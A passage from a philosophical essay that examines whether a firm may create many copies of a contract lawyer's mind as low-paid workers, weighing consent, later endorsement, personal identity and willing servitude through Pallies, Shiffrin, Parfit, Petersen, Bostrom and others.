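Spurs are a harder case. A person's approval of existing matters largely because their relationships and projects depend on that person existing, but the lawyer's home and friends would exist without the spur. The spur's approval may therefore do less to weaken the reason against creating it, although an hour of dull work is also a smaller harm. The thousand copies are in a similar position on their first morning, because most of what they love belongs to a life the lawyer is still living.

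Ignorance is easier to rule out with copies than with a child, because the copies remember the offer and the true answers the lawyer received. But a copy can remember all the terms without ever having considered whether her life is bad for her overall. The firm could explain to some experienced copies why it thinks their lives are bad overall, and ask whether they still approve. This would directly test the question that Pallies leaves to experience. The test would be worthless if someone had reset unhappy copies to earlier versions, as Hanson suggests might happen.

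Unlike her copies, the lawyer isn't attached to their future colleagues or achievements when she considers the offer. She resembles the souls Pallies imagines in Heaven, who choose between an ordinary life and a better one before they are born. He thinks it would be inappropriate for them to choose the ordinary life, because they have no attachments yet. If the lawyer has to be willing to live any of the resulting lives, as Hanson proposes, she may reasonably refuse to create copies who would have been glad to exist. Hanson's procedure is therefore stricter than Pallies's argument requires, and a firm that relied on Pallies would have a motive to drop it. Golub would object to relying on later attitudes. He says our decisions should aim for the best, not for a reasonable lack of regret.

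### An original chosen because its copies would approve

Suppose the firm interviews 10,000 people and chooses the lawyer because her copies would approve of almost any life. Pallies defends approval that evolution has biased, but it is less clear that his defence covers a bias the firm sought out for profit.

The gymnastics example does not depend on where the bias came from, and choosing people for their attitudes is often harmless. A hospital that staffs its night shifts with people who like working at night does not wrong them. If a firm is going to copy somebody, it should choose someone whose copies will be glad, and Pallies's condition of justified belief practically requires this.

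Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, gives a reason to be more suspicious of expected approval when the act itself produces it. Howard describes an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could predict this gratitude. In an example Howard takes from the philosopher John Rawls, a psychiatrist's treatment changes a patient's beliefs so that she later approves of it. If the psychiatrist can say only that the treatment will make her glad she had it, he has explained her gladness without justifying what he did. Howard doesn't dismiss all approval that an act brings about, since a child may come to value piano lessons by taking them. Such approval carries more weight if the person has her own reasons for it.

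Howard's solution is to compare the attitudes the person would have under each option. The clown would also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone, and nobody would have had reason to doubt it. This comparison doesn't work for creation, because if the firm makes no copies, there is no copy to have an attitude.

The firm's conduct is less troubling than the father's or the psychiatrist's because it has not changed the lawyer, but much depends on why it selected her. If it chose her because she loves contract law, her copies will approve because their lives contain something they love, and they might stop approving if the firm moved them to data entry. Pallies's defence seems to cover these copies. If it chose her because she would approve of anything, her copies will approve however the firm changes the job. Their approval would not limit what the firm may do in the way your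 father's approval limits what you may do, since he would be glad if you woke him for a meteor shower but not for a television repeat. The firm would still have to avoid extreme harm and lives massively worse than not existing, but it could otherwise make the copies' lives much worse than necessary and still cite their approval.

Pallies could rightly reply that cheerful people's attitudes deserve as much respect as anyone's, and it would be insulting to tell such a copy that her gladness isn't real. But the firm looked for that gladness to have an excuse for creating her, whereas cheerfulness that evolved had no such purpose behind it. His defence shows that a biased attitude can be reasonable for the person who has it, but not that someone else may choose the bias and then rely on it as permission.

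### A permission to make things worse

Even if the argument shows that creating the thousand copies is permissible, each life is still, by assumption, bad for the copy who lives it. Someone who ranks outcomes by welfare alone will think that each one makes the world worse. Pallies sees an advantage in holding that lives are bad but may be created. Most people think that we may have children but have no duty to, even if the children would be happy. If pessimism is true, this is easy to explain, because no lives are good for the people who live them, and so there is no duty to create any. But the argument doesn't support Hanson's claim that the extra lives would make the future better.

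The copies' approval also weakens only the objection based on harm to the copies. It doesn't weaken the complaint of the other contract lawyers whose pay has collapsed, or settle what creators should do collectively. *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility* (2025) argues that if human existence is bad overall because of an evil it causes, we have a collective duty to prevent the creation of more people, provided that doing so doesn't cause more of the same evil. A firm might therefore wrong none of its copies and still be taking part in a practice that all such firms ought to stop.

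## The objection that no one can consent for the person created

Pallies lets a creator rely on what the person created will think later. Seana Shiffrin objects to the act of creation itself, because it imposes the burdens of a life on someone who never agreed to them. Her article *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) is about human parents. She believes that most children benefit overall from being born, but she still finds it morally problematic to create them.

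### Gold dropped on people who never asked for it

In her main example, which Asheel Singh (2018) retells in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, a rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who don't need money. He can only give it to them by flying over and dropping a hundred cubes of gold. He takes care not to hit anyone, but he knows that a cube could maim or kill. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased, but one of them, Unlucky, gets a broken arm.

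Unlucky may be better off overall, since he has the gold. Shiffrin still thinks Wealthy has harmed him, because she defines harms as conditions that are bad in themselves, such as broken limbs, pain, serious losses and death, whether or not they leave someone worse off. Harms leave a person enduring his life instead of directing it, though this can be less true of a harm he chooses himself. So only the man himself may decide to risk his arm for a cube of gold.

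Shiffrin makes an exception for rescue, so someone may break a drowning woman's arm if there is no other way to pull her out of the water. But Shiffrin holds that nobody may seriously harm a person without her consent to give her a pure benefit, meaning one that improves her life without removing or preventing any harm. Her examples include a supernormal memory and twenty extra points of IQ, and few people would want a stranger to break their arm in their sleep to give them either. Creating a person looks like a pure benefit, because nobody was in trouble beforehand. It also brings serious harms. *Life, Procreation, and Transcendence* (Singh, 2018) quotes Shiffrin's list, which includes pain, disappointment, wrenching moral choices, death, and the risk that the life will go terribly wrong.

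In some ways, this argument is harder for the firm to answer than for parents. Singh mentions DeGrazia's suggestion that parents usually expose a child to harm without imposing it. The firm imposes long hours and low pay on its copies, because it offers them nothing else. Singh also discusses Rivka Weinberg, who replies to Shiffrin that children have no right of consent for their parents to violate. But a copy is a competent adult from its first minute. It also begins with a loss that no baby suffers, because the home and friends it remembers now belong to the woman it was copied from.

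Shiffrin thinks it is wrong to create a person without undertaking to share or relieve the burdens that person will bear, though she doesn't conclude that nobody should have children. Singh doubts that this undertaking makes having children permissible, because compensating someone later can't justify an earlier harm. That seems too quick, since a parent can make the commitment before conceiving the child, so it can be part of the act of having the child. If Shiffrin is right, the firm would owe its copies continuing help. In Hanson's 1994 example, by contrast, the copy can owe money for its own hardware.

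### What the islanders would have said

Wealthy might answer that the islanders would have agreed if he had been able to ask them. Shiffrin accepts such hypothetical consent in rescues, where something of great importance is at stake. But when the aim is only to benefit someone whose particular wishes are unknown, she presumes that the person would refuse unless there is evidence to the contrary.

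Singh divides hypothetical consent into two kinds. Objective hypothetical consent is what any reasonable person ought to agree to, whatever she happens to want. In his example, a tour leader wakes a group sleeping on a train with a mild electric shock so that they don't miss a magnificent sunset. Most of us would forgive him, but less readily if the current might burn or scar some of the passengers, however beautiful the sunset. Singh concludes that objective hypothetical consent can excuse only trivial harms when the aim is a pure benefit, and the harms of a life are serious, long-lasting and hard to escape. An hour of dull work might be a trivial harm to a spur, but only if the spur's ending is not a serious harm.

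Subjective hypothetical consent is what it would be rational for a particular person to agree to, given her own aims. Singh imagines a version of Wealthy who knows each islander so well that he is almost certain they would take the risk, and admits that this might change how we judge him, or at least how much we think he owes Unlucky. Singh denies that parents are ever in this position. People who don't exist have no preferences, and even siblings often turn out to want very different things.

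The firm is very nearly in that position, because a copy starts with the lawyer's aims and the firm can ask her about them. Copying therefore removes most of Singh's reason for rejecting subjective hypothetical consent. But the lawyer answers while she still has the comfortable life, so the firm can learn from her answer what a copy would have said only if she answers as if she were one of the thousand copies.

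Pallies relies only on good reason to believe that the person *will* approve, not on either kind. He replies to Singh that a creator can have such reason without knowing the person's particular aims. He agrees with Singh that it would be paternalistic and unpromising to defend having children by appealing to what the children *ought* to accept.

Singh criticised the appeal to later approval in *Furthering the Case for Anti-Natalism* (2012). According to Metz's *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar's Better Never to Have Been* (2012), Singh argued that people rarely endorse their creation in the relevant sense, and that the appeal faces counterexamples. He also argued that no standard moral theory explains why later gladness would make it permissible to harm someone without consent. In 2018 he added that endorsement is a private attitude whereas consent is a transaction between people,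 so someone can consent under duress to something he never endorses.

Pallies's meteor shower case partly meets the demand for an explanation. Waking your father breaks Shiffrin's rule, because it makes him significantly more ill without saving him from anything worse, yet many people would think it was fine. But it may be fine partly because he is your father and you share years of give and take. Suppose Wealthy had surveyed a neighbouring island and found that people there were glad of the gold despite their broken arms. He could then predict approval quite well, but he would still be a stranger to the people he dropped gold on. A firm that predicts its copies' approval by polling earlier copies is more like Wealthy in this case than like you waking your father.

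Singh now describes himself as "a recovering anti-natalist". In *Life, Procreation, and Transcendence*, he still gives weight to the consent argument but holds that a duty to prevent human extinction can outweigh it. That duty doesn't justify the firm's copying, because humanity's survival doesn't depend on creating more contract lawyers.

### The copy's own past self

So far, the person who decides and the person created have been different people. Defenders of copying can deny this. The copy remembers signing, and if the lawyer who signed was its past self, then the copy itself consented.

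Singh uses a definition from the political philosopher A. John Simmons, in which consenting means giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. On this definition, the lawyer's signature covers a copy's life only if that life is hers, which depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person today with someone later. In one of his examples, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different brother's body, and two people wake up who both remember being him. He can't be identical to both, because they are two people. But each has everything that would have counted as Parfit's survival if the other transplant had failed. Parfit concluded that identity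 is not what matters, and that dividing is about as good as ordinary survival.

If he is right, then at the moment of copying the lawyer is as closely related to each of the thousand copies as she is to the woman who will wake up in her bed tomorrow. If this relation gives people the right to decide about their own futures, she may consent for all of the copies.

This defence has an awkward consequence, because psychological connections weaken over time. Parfit thought great imprudence could be morally wrong because this weakening makes it in some ways like harming another person. The lawyer's authority would be greatest over a copy on its first morning, and much weaker over one that has spent thirty years in the job and forgotten most of her life. But a copy's endorsement becomes better evidence the longer it lives, so the firm could not have both good consent and good evidence for the same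 stretch of the copy's life.

It also matters who benefits. We let people sign thirty-year mortgages partly because the person who makes the payments will also live in the house. In the lawyer's case, one successor keeps the comfortable life while the other thousand do the work, and they don't benefit from her comfort, however closely they resemble her.

Many philosophers think a copy would be a new person. Eric Olson and others hold that we are living animals, so a person stays where her body is. On this view, the copy has only quasi-memories, which represent someone else's experiences from the inside. It would then be false to tell the copy "you agreed to this", and Shiffrin's objection would apply in full. The lawyer would be at best a proxy, like a relative who decides for a patient in a coma. She would be unusually well informed, but we expect a proxy to decide in the patient's interests,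 and we would not trust a relative who was being paid by the surgeon.

David Lewis's *Survival and Identity* (1976) offers a way to argue that every copy signed the consent agreement. Lewis thought that when a person divides, there were several people all along, who shared a body and every thought until the division, much as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. On this view, if someone signs an agreement for a firm to make 1,000 copies, 1,001 people sign it. But the number of people who signed then depends on what happens afterwards. If the firm secretly makes another 50,000 copies, then 51,001 people signed, and the extra 50,000 are among the signatories of an agreement that never permitted their creation.

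### One chance in 1,001

These disagreements affect what the lawyer should think she is risking. If she regards all 1,001 successors as equally herself, her chance of keeping the comfortable life is 1 in 1,001. This isn't quite an ordinary probability, since nothing random happens. She knows that one successor will go home and a thousand won't, and Parfit would say there is no further fact about which of them she will be. But if they all wake up with their eyes closed, each can sensibly wonder which one she is, and should think it very unlikely that she is the one going home.

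Let C be the value of the comfortable life, s the value of a copy's life and n the number of copies, on a scale where a life worth zero is no better or worse than no life. If the lawyer treats the copying as a lottery over her own future, she should agree only if

(C + ns) / (n + 1) ≥ C.

This simplifies to s ≥ C, so the number of copies makes no difference. If C is 10 and s is 1, the copies' lives are worth living, but her expected future falls from 10 to about 1.01 and she should refuse. The firm could offer a bonus to the successor who goes home, but to make the lottery fair, the bonus would have to be worth 1,000 × 9 = 9,000, or 900 times the value of her comfortable life.

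Now suppose she counts only the original. She then risks nothing, because the original goes home whatever happens to the copies, so she is consenting for other people. She should agree for any fee, even if s is −5 and the copies' lives are miserable.

Third, she may think of the copies as extra lives of her own and add them up. With the same numbers, the total rises from 10 to 1,010, and she should agree whenever s is above zero. This is close to the test that Hanson's lawyer applied in 1994. Adding the lives together assumes that a gain to one successor can make up for what another goes through, which someone who thinks of the copies as separate people will deny.

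The firm can't tell from her signature which calculation she made. The lottery is the closest to ordinary consent, because she agrees to a copy's life as one she may have to live instead of her own. Hardly anyone comfortable would agree to a subsistence wage on those terms, but someone whose own life is worth only 1 would lose nothing by it. A firm that wanted this kind of consent would therefore have to recruit people who were already badly off, and there are well-known reasons to worry about the consent of people with no good alternatives.

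### The man who thinks his copies are nothing to him

Some originals would openly consider only their own interests when consenting. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* expected firms to find such egoists. If an egoist is right that his copies are nothing to him, he has no more authority to consent for them than for any other strangers. He may have that authority if he is wrong and each copy is as much his future as the person who goes home after signing, but then he misunderstood what he was agreeing to.

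A defender could reply that carelessness doesn't usually cancel consent. A young smoker may not care about the old man he will become, but he still has the right to smoke. This is a fair reply on Parfit's view. But the smoker knows that any illness will be his own, whereas the egoist agreed because he was sure that any harm would fall on someone else.

The copies would inherit his egoism, so each would care only about itself and not about the man who signed. The same participant in the discussion thought that once wages were low, people facing starvation would agree to have their minds extensively modified in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain. The egoist's copies could easily receive such an offer, and they couldn't expect help from the original.

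### Taking the consent back

A volunteer in a medical trial may leave whenever she likes, even if she remembers signing the consent form. A copy can't undo its creation, but it can want to stop working or refuse to be copied again. The firm can't justify keeping the copy at work by citing the lawyer's signature, because the copy either is the lawyer and can withdraw her consent, or is someone else and never gave consent.

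The firm would need a promise, because a promise can bind someone who has changed her mind. But nobody can promise on a stranger's behalf, so this works only if the copy is the same person as the lawyer. Even then, a promise to work indefinitely with no way to quit would be close to selling oneself into slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a free society should not enforce such a sale.

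Parfit has an example that might help the firm. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. When he does beg her, years later, Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel that only the young man could have released her. The firm could similarly say that it made a commitment to the lawyer who signed, and that the tired copy who wants to leave cannot release it. But the lawyer gave away years of someone's work rather than land, and if the tired copy is no longer the woman who signed, it is hard to see why that woman's promise should bind her.

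A right to withdraw is worth little if the only alternative to working is erasure. Hanson notes in *The Future of Slavery* that an emulation whose income falls can run more slowly and remain free. If the firm guaranteed each copy enough money to run slowly, a copy could stop working without dying, and Singh could no longer say that it could not escape the harms of its life without great sacrifice. The guarantee would be fairly cheap, and it would be hard to believe a firm that refused to give it but said its copies were free to leave.

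The lawyer may change her mind too. She can refuse to let the firm make more copies, but she surely can't have the existing thousand erased, even though they were allowed to exist only because she consented. In "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm written as an encyclopedia entry, an original tries to withdraw his consent. Miguel Acevedo, a graduate student, lets researchers make the first brain scan that runs properly, and for years laboratories copy it only with his permission. Then people start sharing it without asking. He tries to stop them, but the courts rule that he has no right to control its use. Each new copy still wakes up as willing as he was on the day of the scan, cheerful and curious about what experiment it is in. It doesn't know that he later objected, because the scan was made before anyone understood the dangers.

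### Blaming the copy for what its clan does

Another participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* proposed that the law should treat all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes and responsibility for one another's crimes. The group could govern itself as it liked, even as a dictatorship. The participant argued that a copy enslaved by the others would have only itself to blame, because complaining that a near-perfect duplicate is oppressing you is "all but an admission that you would oppress others".

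A person who would do wrong in someone else's place can still be wronged. When one pickpocket robs another, it is still theft, and the victim is entitled to his wallet back. If your duplicate treats you badly, you do learn something unpleasant about yourself, but less than it may seem, because the copy in charge has had power over the others and the enslaved copy has not. People with power often do things they would not have expected of themselves.

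A critic in the same discussion pointed out that copies form a continuum, from exact duplicates to beings more like children who start out with a few of their parent's traits. Lawmakers would have to decide at what point a copy gains the right to leave its group and the other members lose the right to end its life. The critic also asked about someone who arranges, before copying, that one copy will suffer abuse and the other will benefit. The arrangement can't be binding if the abused copy can appeal to a law against abuse, but if the copy has no such appeal, the original's agreement has made the abuse legal.

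The participant who made the proposal suggested something like child protective services for copies, and a yearly limit, tied to economic growth, on how many could leave. But protective services would be unnecessary if a copy complaining about its clan were only complaining about itself.

### Volunteers and promising children

All of this assumes that the original could consent. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson disputes Caplan's claim that all emulations would be slaves. He says the first scans would destroy the brains of highly paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, who would live in a world that forbids slavery and would not expect to become slaves. He admits he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery will stay the same. If those attitudes changed, the volunteers' consent would not cover what happened to their copies, because the volunteers agreed on the understanding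 that slavery was illegal.

Hanson predicts that "soon after", the scans would be of "the most promising young children", though he doesn't say that scanning them would be right. His next sentence refers to "these volunteers", as though the children were among them. But a young child can't consent to the destruction of her brain, let alone to an unlimited number of copies.

If the person to be scanned is a child, her parents might consent for her. We let parents consent to dangerous surgery when a child needs it, and a scan that saved a dying child could perhaps count as a rescue in Shiffrin's sense. Scanning a healthy child because she is promising would not count, because it would destroy her body to give her, at best, a pure benefit. Her parents would also be deciding for everyone who later descends from the scan. Hanson mentions that parents in hard times sometimes sold their children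 into slavery, since it was better to be fed than dead, but parents who had a healthy child scanned for her promise would not have the excuse of hunger.

The appeal to a copy's own past self doesn't help here either. An adult emulation descended from the child might remember going to the clinic, but it would not remember agreeing to anything that could count as consent. The firm could let one emulation of the child grow up and ask her before making any copies. But by then her brain would be gone, and she would depend on someone to pay for her hardware. If she said no, the firm could copy the original scan instead.

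One bad consent would also matter far more than it does in an ordinary labour market. Hanson observes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive emulation could fill a whole slave sector. Even without slavery, if the child turned out to be as productive as her parents hoped, a clan of billions could descend from her, though she never agreed to any of it.

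## The objection that willingness made to order does not count

A child's consent is easy to reject because she doesn't understand the offer. An adult's is harder to reject when he understands the offer perfectly and would say yes to almost anything. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively claim that "informed consent is not reliably sufficient to safeguard the interests of AIs", even AIs as capable as a human adult. They have two situations particularly in mind. Someone may build a mind that is sure to consent. Or an unusually compliant individual may copy itself, because compliance is in demand, until its copies form an "enormous exploited underclass".

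Bostrom and Shulman think consent matters. They say that nobody should put a mind to work without its informed consent if it can give it, and that creators should design and treat minds so that they will probably approve of having been created. But they also say we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. On this view, creators owe it to the minds they make to seek their approval, but can't use that approval to excuse misery.

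They write mainly about artificial minds, but a clan fits their description of the compliant individual almost exactly, though it fits their description of engineered consent much less well. The contract lawyer got her character from her genes, her parents and luck, not from a designer, and then a firm found her. An objection to building willing workers may therefore not apply to a firm that only looks for them.

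### Voluntary slaves

Bostrom had raised the problem earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". He asks whether working digital minds would be slaves or free employees, and doubts that the answer matters much. A free worker on a subsistence wage spends it all on staying alive, and a slave's owner would have to pay for the same upkeep. If a law gave free workers more than subsistence, investors could copy workers so compliant that they would hand the extra money back to the investors. Bostrom thinks that with emulations, investors might get quite close to this level of compliance just by choosing from the existing range of human characters.

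In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one participant called this kind of selection fanciful and added that workers near subsistence have little to donate. That is true, but Bostrom brought in the donors to show what could happen if wages were higher. Hanson objected that having a low wage is not like being a slave. He has a point, because Bostrom compares only what the two workers can buy, and a free worker can also refuse an order or leave. These rights would matter a great deal to the lawyer's copies if they came to dislike the firm, but very little to copies who never refuse anything, which are the ones investors would want.

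Bostrom also describes a typical short-lived worker who wakes up rested and eager to start. He remembers graduating at the top of his class after years of training, then having a holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech with music. It doesn't bother him much that his employer will end his life that evening, because emulations who worried about death were less productive and nobody chose to copy them.

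This worker's eagerness falls somewhere between found and engineered. The employer may not have altered his character at all, but it arranged the mood in which every copy begins. People have long sought agreement from others who were in a good mood. Here the employer can save that mood and reuse it for millions of copies, none of whom will ever have to live with the decision in an ordinary mood.

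### A mind that wants to do laundry

The fullest debate about made-to-order willingness concerns robots. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends building artificial persons designed to want to do work that humans find unpleasant. His example is a robot that finds freshly washed clothes as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. Petersen says that slavery requires forcing someone to work against her will, and nobody has to force this robot. He defends creating robots with these desires from the start, but not giving the desires to an existing person who would have objected to them.

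In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. He argues that pushing the button for someone who loves laundry doesn't wrong the launderer, because the launderer never existed without that love. If you had pushed the button for a sculptor instead, you would have made somebody else. Nor are you treating the launderer as a mere means, which Kant forbids, since the launderer wants clean laundry too. Petersen adds that if the launderer ever reasoned its way out of loving laundry, it would be wrong to make it carry on, and that if everyone stopped wearing clothes, we would owe it clothes dirtied just so that it could wash them.

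One of Petersen's arguments suits copies even better than robots. He imagines that in the distant future, natural selection produces humans who like nothing more than helping others. They would be as free as we are, he argues, and it would not be wrong to give birth to one. He concludes that an exact duplicate made by the Person-o-Matic, his imaginary machine for making people, would be just as free, since the two differ only in how they came to exist. Petersen has to imagine the naturally produced person, but a copying firm starts with a real one and duplicates her.

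But the launderer wants nothing that its job takes away, whereas the lawyer's copies start out with human needs and a home they can't return to. Petersen considers the Aristotelian idea that a certain way of living is naturally good for humans, so that engineering them away from it would damage their well-being. He points out that this objection wouldn't count against making robots, which have no natural way of living. It might well count against the firm, because an emulation has a human psychology.

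The firm could try to solve this by removing the homesickness from the lawyer's stored state before it starts any copies. If each copy is the lawyer, the firm is changing the desires of someone who already exists, and on Petersen's view it should get her agreement. If each copy is a new person, it never had the homesickness, and by his argument the change has wronged nobody. But in that case the firm can't claim that the copy consented to anything.

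Petersen is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion. He rules out designing people who will predictably be miserable or who crave tasks that are dangerous for them, and he sometimes still feels there is "something ethically fishy" about the rest. He also warned in 2007 that anyone able to build such servants would have a great incentive to justify doing so, and that we should leave a wide margin for error. A firm with a cheap and willing original would have the same incentive to justify copying it.

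### The deferential wife

Petersen's argument is about whether anyone frustrates the launderer's desires. A person can get everything she wants and still have something wrong with how she regards herself. In an essay first published in 1973 and reissued as *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 2012), the philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She willingly moves to another city for his job because her own friendships seem insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his.

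A servile person may be perfectly happy. Hill is puzzled that her behaviour still seems morally defective, because if she sacrifices only her own interests, it isn't clear what right anyone has to complain. His answer in *Self-respect reconsidered* (Hill, 2012) is that she either doesn't realise she has the same basic rights as everyone else or doesn't value them enough. Nobody has to earn these rights, so servility is different from having a low opinion of one's talents. A lawyer can know that she is mediocre and still object when somebody cheats her.

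Suppose two lawyers accept the same offer from the firm. One knows she could hold out for more but decides she would rather have the work. The other thinks that someone like her has no right to refuse. Their copies might do equally well and be equally glad to exist, so asking the copies about their lives would not reveal this difference between the lawyers. The difference still affects their consent, because consent in Simmons's sense gives up a freedom of one's own, and it is hard to see how a person could knowingly give up a freedom she doesn't think she has. The firm could check by asking each lawyer whether she thinks she is entitled to refuse.

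This objection applies even when nobody designed the person to be willing. Nobody built the deferential wife, and it makes no difference whether her servility came from upbringing or temperament. If the original is servile, her copies will be too, and the firm will have a thousand people who don't know what they could ask for.

### The cow and the two probes

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, use self-respect to argue against Petersen. They borrow an example from the novelist Douglas Adams, a talking cow that looks forward to killing itself so that a restaurant customer can have steak. They object that the cow has the mind of a person and thinks its life matters less than somebody's dinner, and they blame its creators. They don't press the complaint that it could have had a longer and happier life in a meadow, since creators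 have no duty to make the happiest possible creature. They propose that anyone who designs an AI with human moral status should give it a proper appreciation of its own value.

Although "design" seems the wrong word for what the firm does, the firm decides what its workers will think of themselves almost as surely as a designer would, because it can inspect thousands of originals and choose among them. We don't blame parents for having a child who turns out servile, but unlike the firm, they can't inspect her adult character before deciding to have her. A firm that picks a lawyer because she is servile is therefore open to much the same blame as the creators of the cow, but a firm that picks one who loves contracts and would sue over an unpaid bonus is not.

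Schwitzgebel and Garza find another of their cases, Sun Probe, harder. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off on a three-day dive into the Sun. It dives joyfully, collecting valuable data until it dissolves. Science may be worth dying for, so the probe doesn't obviously lack self-respect. They suspect the problem is its history, and compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets people with other values, and eventually chooses the same mission. By then the two probes may differ only in their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own. So they propose that any mind able to reflect on its values should have a real opportunity, over time, to explore other values and change its own.

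They don't consider what would happen if someone copied Second Probe on the morning of its launch. The copy would have three days to live, like Sun Probe, but would remember its childhood and the careers it decided against. If it is the same person as Second Probe, it has already had its opportunity. If it is a new person, it has had no opportunity of its own, but it still has all the reasons Second Probe worked out. It would be strange to insist that it grow up again to reach a conclusion it remembers reaching. So this argument seems weak against copying an adult who formed her values in the ordinary way.

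The objection is stronger against what the firm may do afterwards. After fifteen years, the lawyer might get tired of contracts and take up gardening. A spur that lasts an hour has no time to change its mind like this, and neither does a worker whose employer erases him every evening and starts the same saved state again the next morning. In a thousand days, he and his replacements will have done almost three years of work without any of them having time for second thoughts. The employer can bring this about through scheduling alone, without a designer.

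### Wanting what someone else wants

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy, or capacity to govern themselves. He makes his example as favourable to Petersen as he can. The servants in it are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy serving, never do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. Nobody has overwritten any earlier desires they had. But all their desires are connected with serving. Bales concludes that we have strong reasons not to create such servants, though other reasons could outweigh these.

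Part of his argument is that the servants' desires all come from somebody else's. They vacuum because someone wants a clean room and cook because someone wants to eat. Schwitzgebel and Garza show how odd this could get with the example of a robot butler whose owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The butler has to follow those circular preferences.

This criticism would not apply to most clans. The lawyer would love contract law whatever the firm wanted, and she has other interests. Bales makes a similar point about labradors, which humans bred to enjoy fetching. He doesn't count them as willing servants, since they have many desires of their own and often want to fetch more than their owners want them to. He also accepts that artificial servants with a wider range of desires might keep their autonomy.

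Bales also objects to how the servants get their desires. He thinks an influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for her agency. Evolution can't disrespect anyone, but a creator can, by giving a person desires because they suit the creator. This argument requires someone who shapes the desires, and it isn't obvious that the firm does, since it didn't make the lawyer love contracts. But the firm went looking for somebody who loved contracts because that is profitable, and this is why the person running on a particular machine loves them.

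Which of these facts matters depends again on who the copy is. If she is the lawyer, the firm has found someone with the right interests, as any employer tries to. If she is a new person, the firm has given her a complete set of desires for its own profit, which is close to what Bales condemns. But he suspects that choosing a being's goals can be compatible with its autonomy if the creator cares about its flourishing and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish. A copy with savings and a real right to leave might meet that condition, but a copy that lasts only until evening would not.

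Petersen asks who is wronged, and Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. If a husband changes his wife's order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier, he may act wrongly even if she is no worse off. That is right, but the husband overrode a choice his wife had already made, and the launderer did not yet exist to make one. Bales also uses an example closer to the launderer's case, from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery.

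### One agreeable person is enough

The objections from self-respect and autonomy have little force if the original isn't servile and has plenty of interests, the firm hasn't edited anything, and the copies can leave. Bostrom and Shulman's worry about the compliant individual still applies, because it requires only a buyer who profits from compliance.

Consent protects workers largely because other workers can refuse. Suppose a firm needs 100,000 lawyers, and only one lawyer in 10,000 would accept a subsistence wage. If it asks a million lawyers, about a hundred will accept. It has to offer more to fill the other 99,900 or so jobs, and the hundred who accepted will probably benefit too. Once the firm can make copies, it needs only one acceptance, and if it asks 50,000 lawyers, the chance of getting at least one is more than 99 per cent. The other lawyers can still refuse, but their refusals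 no longer improve the terms.

A firm that searches widely enough can therefore get valid consent to almost any terms. Bostrom and Shulman notice a similar problem with voting. They say that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

The firm could try to check the quality of the consent by asking the lawyer whether she is happy to be someone who accepts so little. Some theories of welfare use a similar test and count a preference only if the person also wants to have it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that a digital mind could probably be built to meet such requirements even if its preferences were as easy to satisfy as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. A copying firm wouldn't even have to build in this approval of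 one's own preferences, because it could copy one of the many agreeable people who are proud of being agreeable.

A defender can reply that the lawyer who said yes got what she wanted, and that those who said no have no right to stop her. It would be patronising to call her a victim because others would have asked for more. This is a good answer for one lawyer who takes one job. But a buyer can take unfair advantage of a cheerful person as well as a desperate one. If the firm could easily have paid double, and would have done so for anyone more demanding, then her copies have no savings when the work runs out only because she was easy to please.

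In a competitive market, the firm may truthfully say that it would go out of business if it paid more. Its customers then get most of the benefit, and no single firm can fix the problem. Bostrom and Shulman argue that profit-seeking firms may lack the sympathy that parents normally have for their children, so the law must prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. Such a law would have to apply even to copies who would happily do without it. If Bostrom is right about workers who give their wages back, it would also have to guarantee things that a copy can't hand over to its employer, such as rest, or enough running time to find out whether it still wants the job.

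## What selecting for willingness does to endorsement as evidence

Once a firm has copied the one person who accepted its terms, her copies can soon outnumber everyone who refused. A survey of workers about their lives will then mostly reach her copies, which makes it harder to treat the copies' gladness as evidence of welfare.

### How the willing come to outnumber the rest

Hanson described this process himself in 1994. He thought few people today who would make productive emulations would be willing to work at subsistence wages. If values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling once hardly anyone found further copies worth making. But each time the wage drops, people who find it too low stop making copies while others continue. Before long, most emulations are copies of the few originals willing to work for the least, and share their values, so he predicted that most would value even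 a hard life. Hanson expected investors to speed this up by lending to capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values", because they would be most likely to repay.

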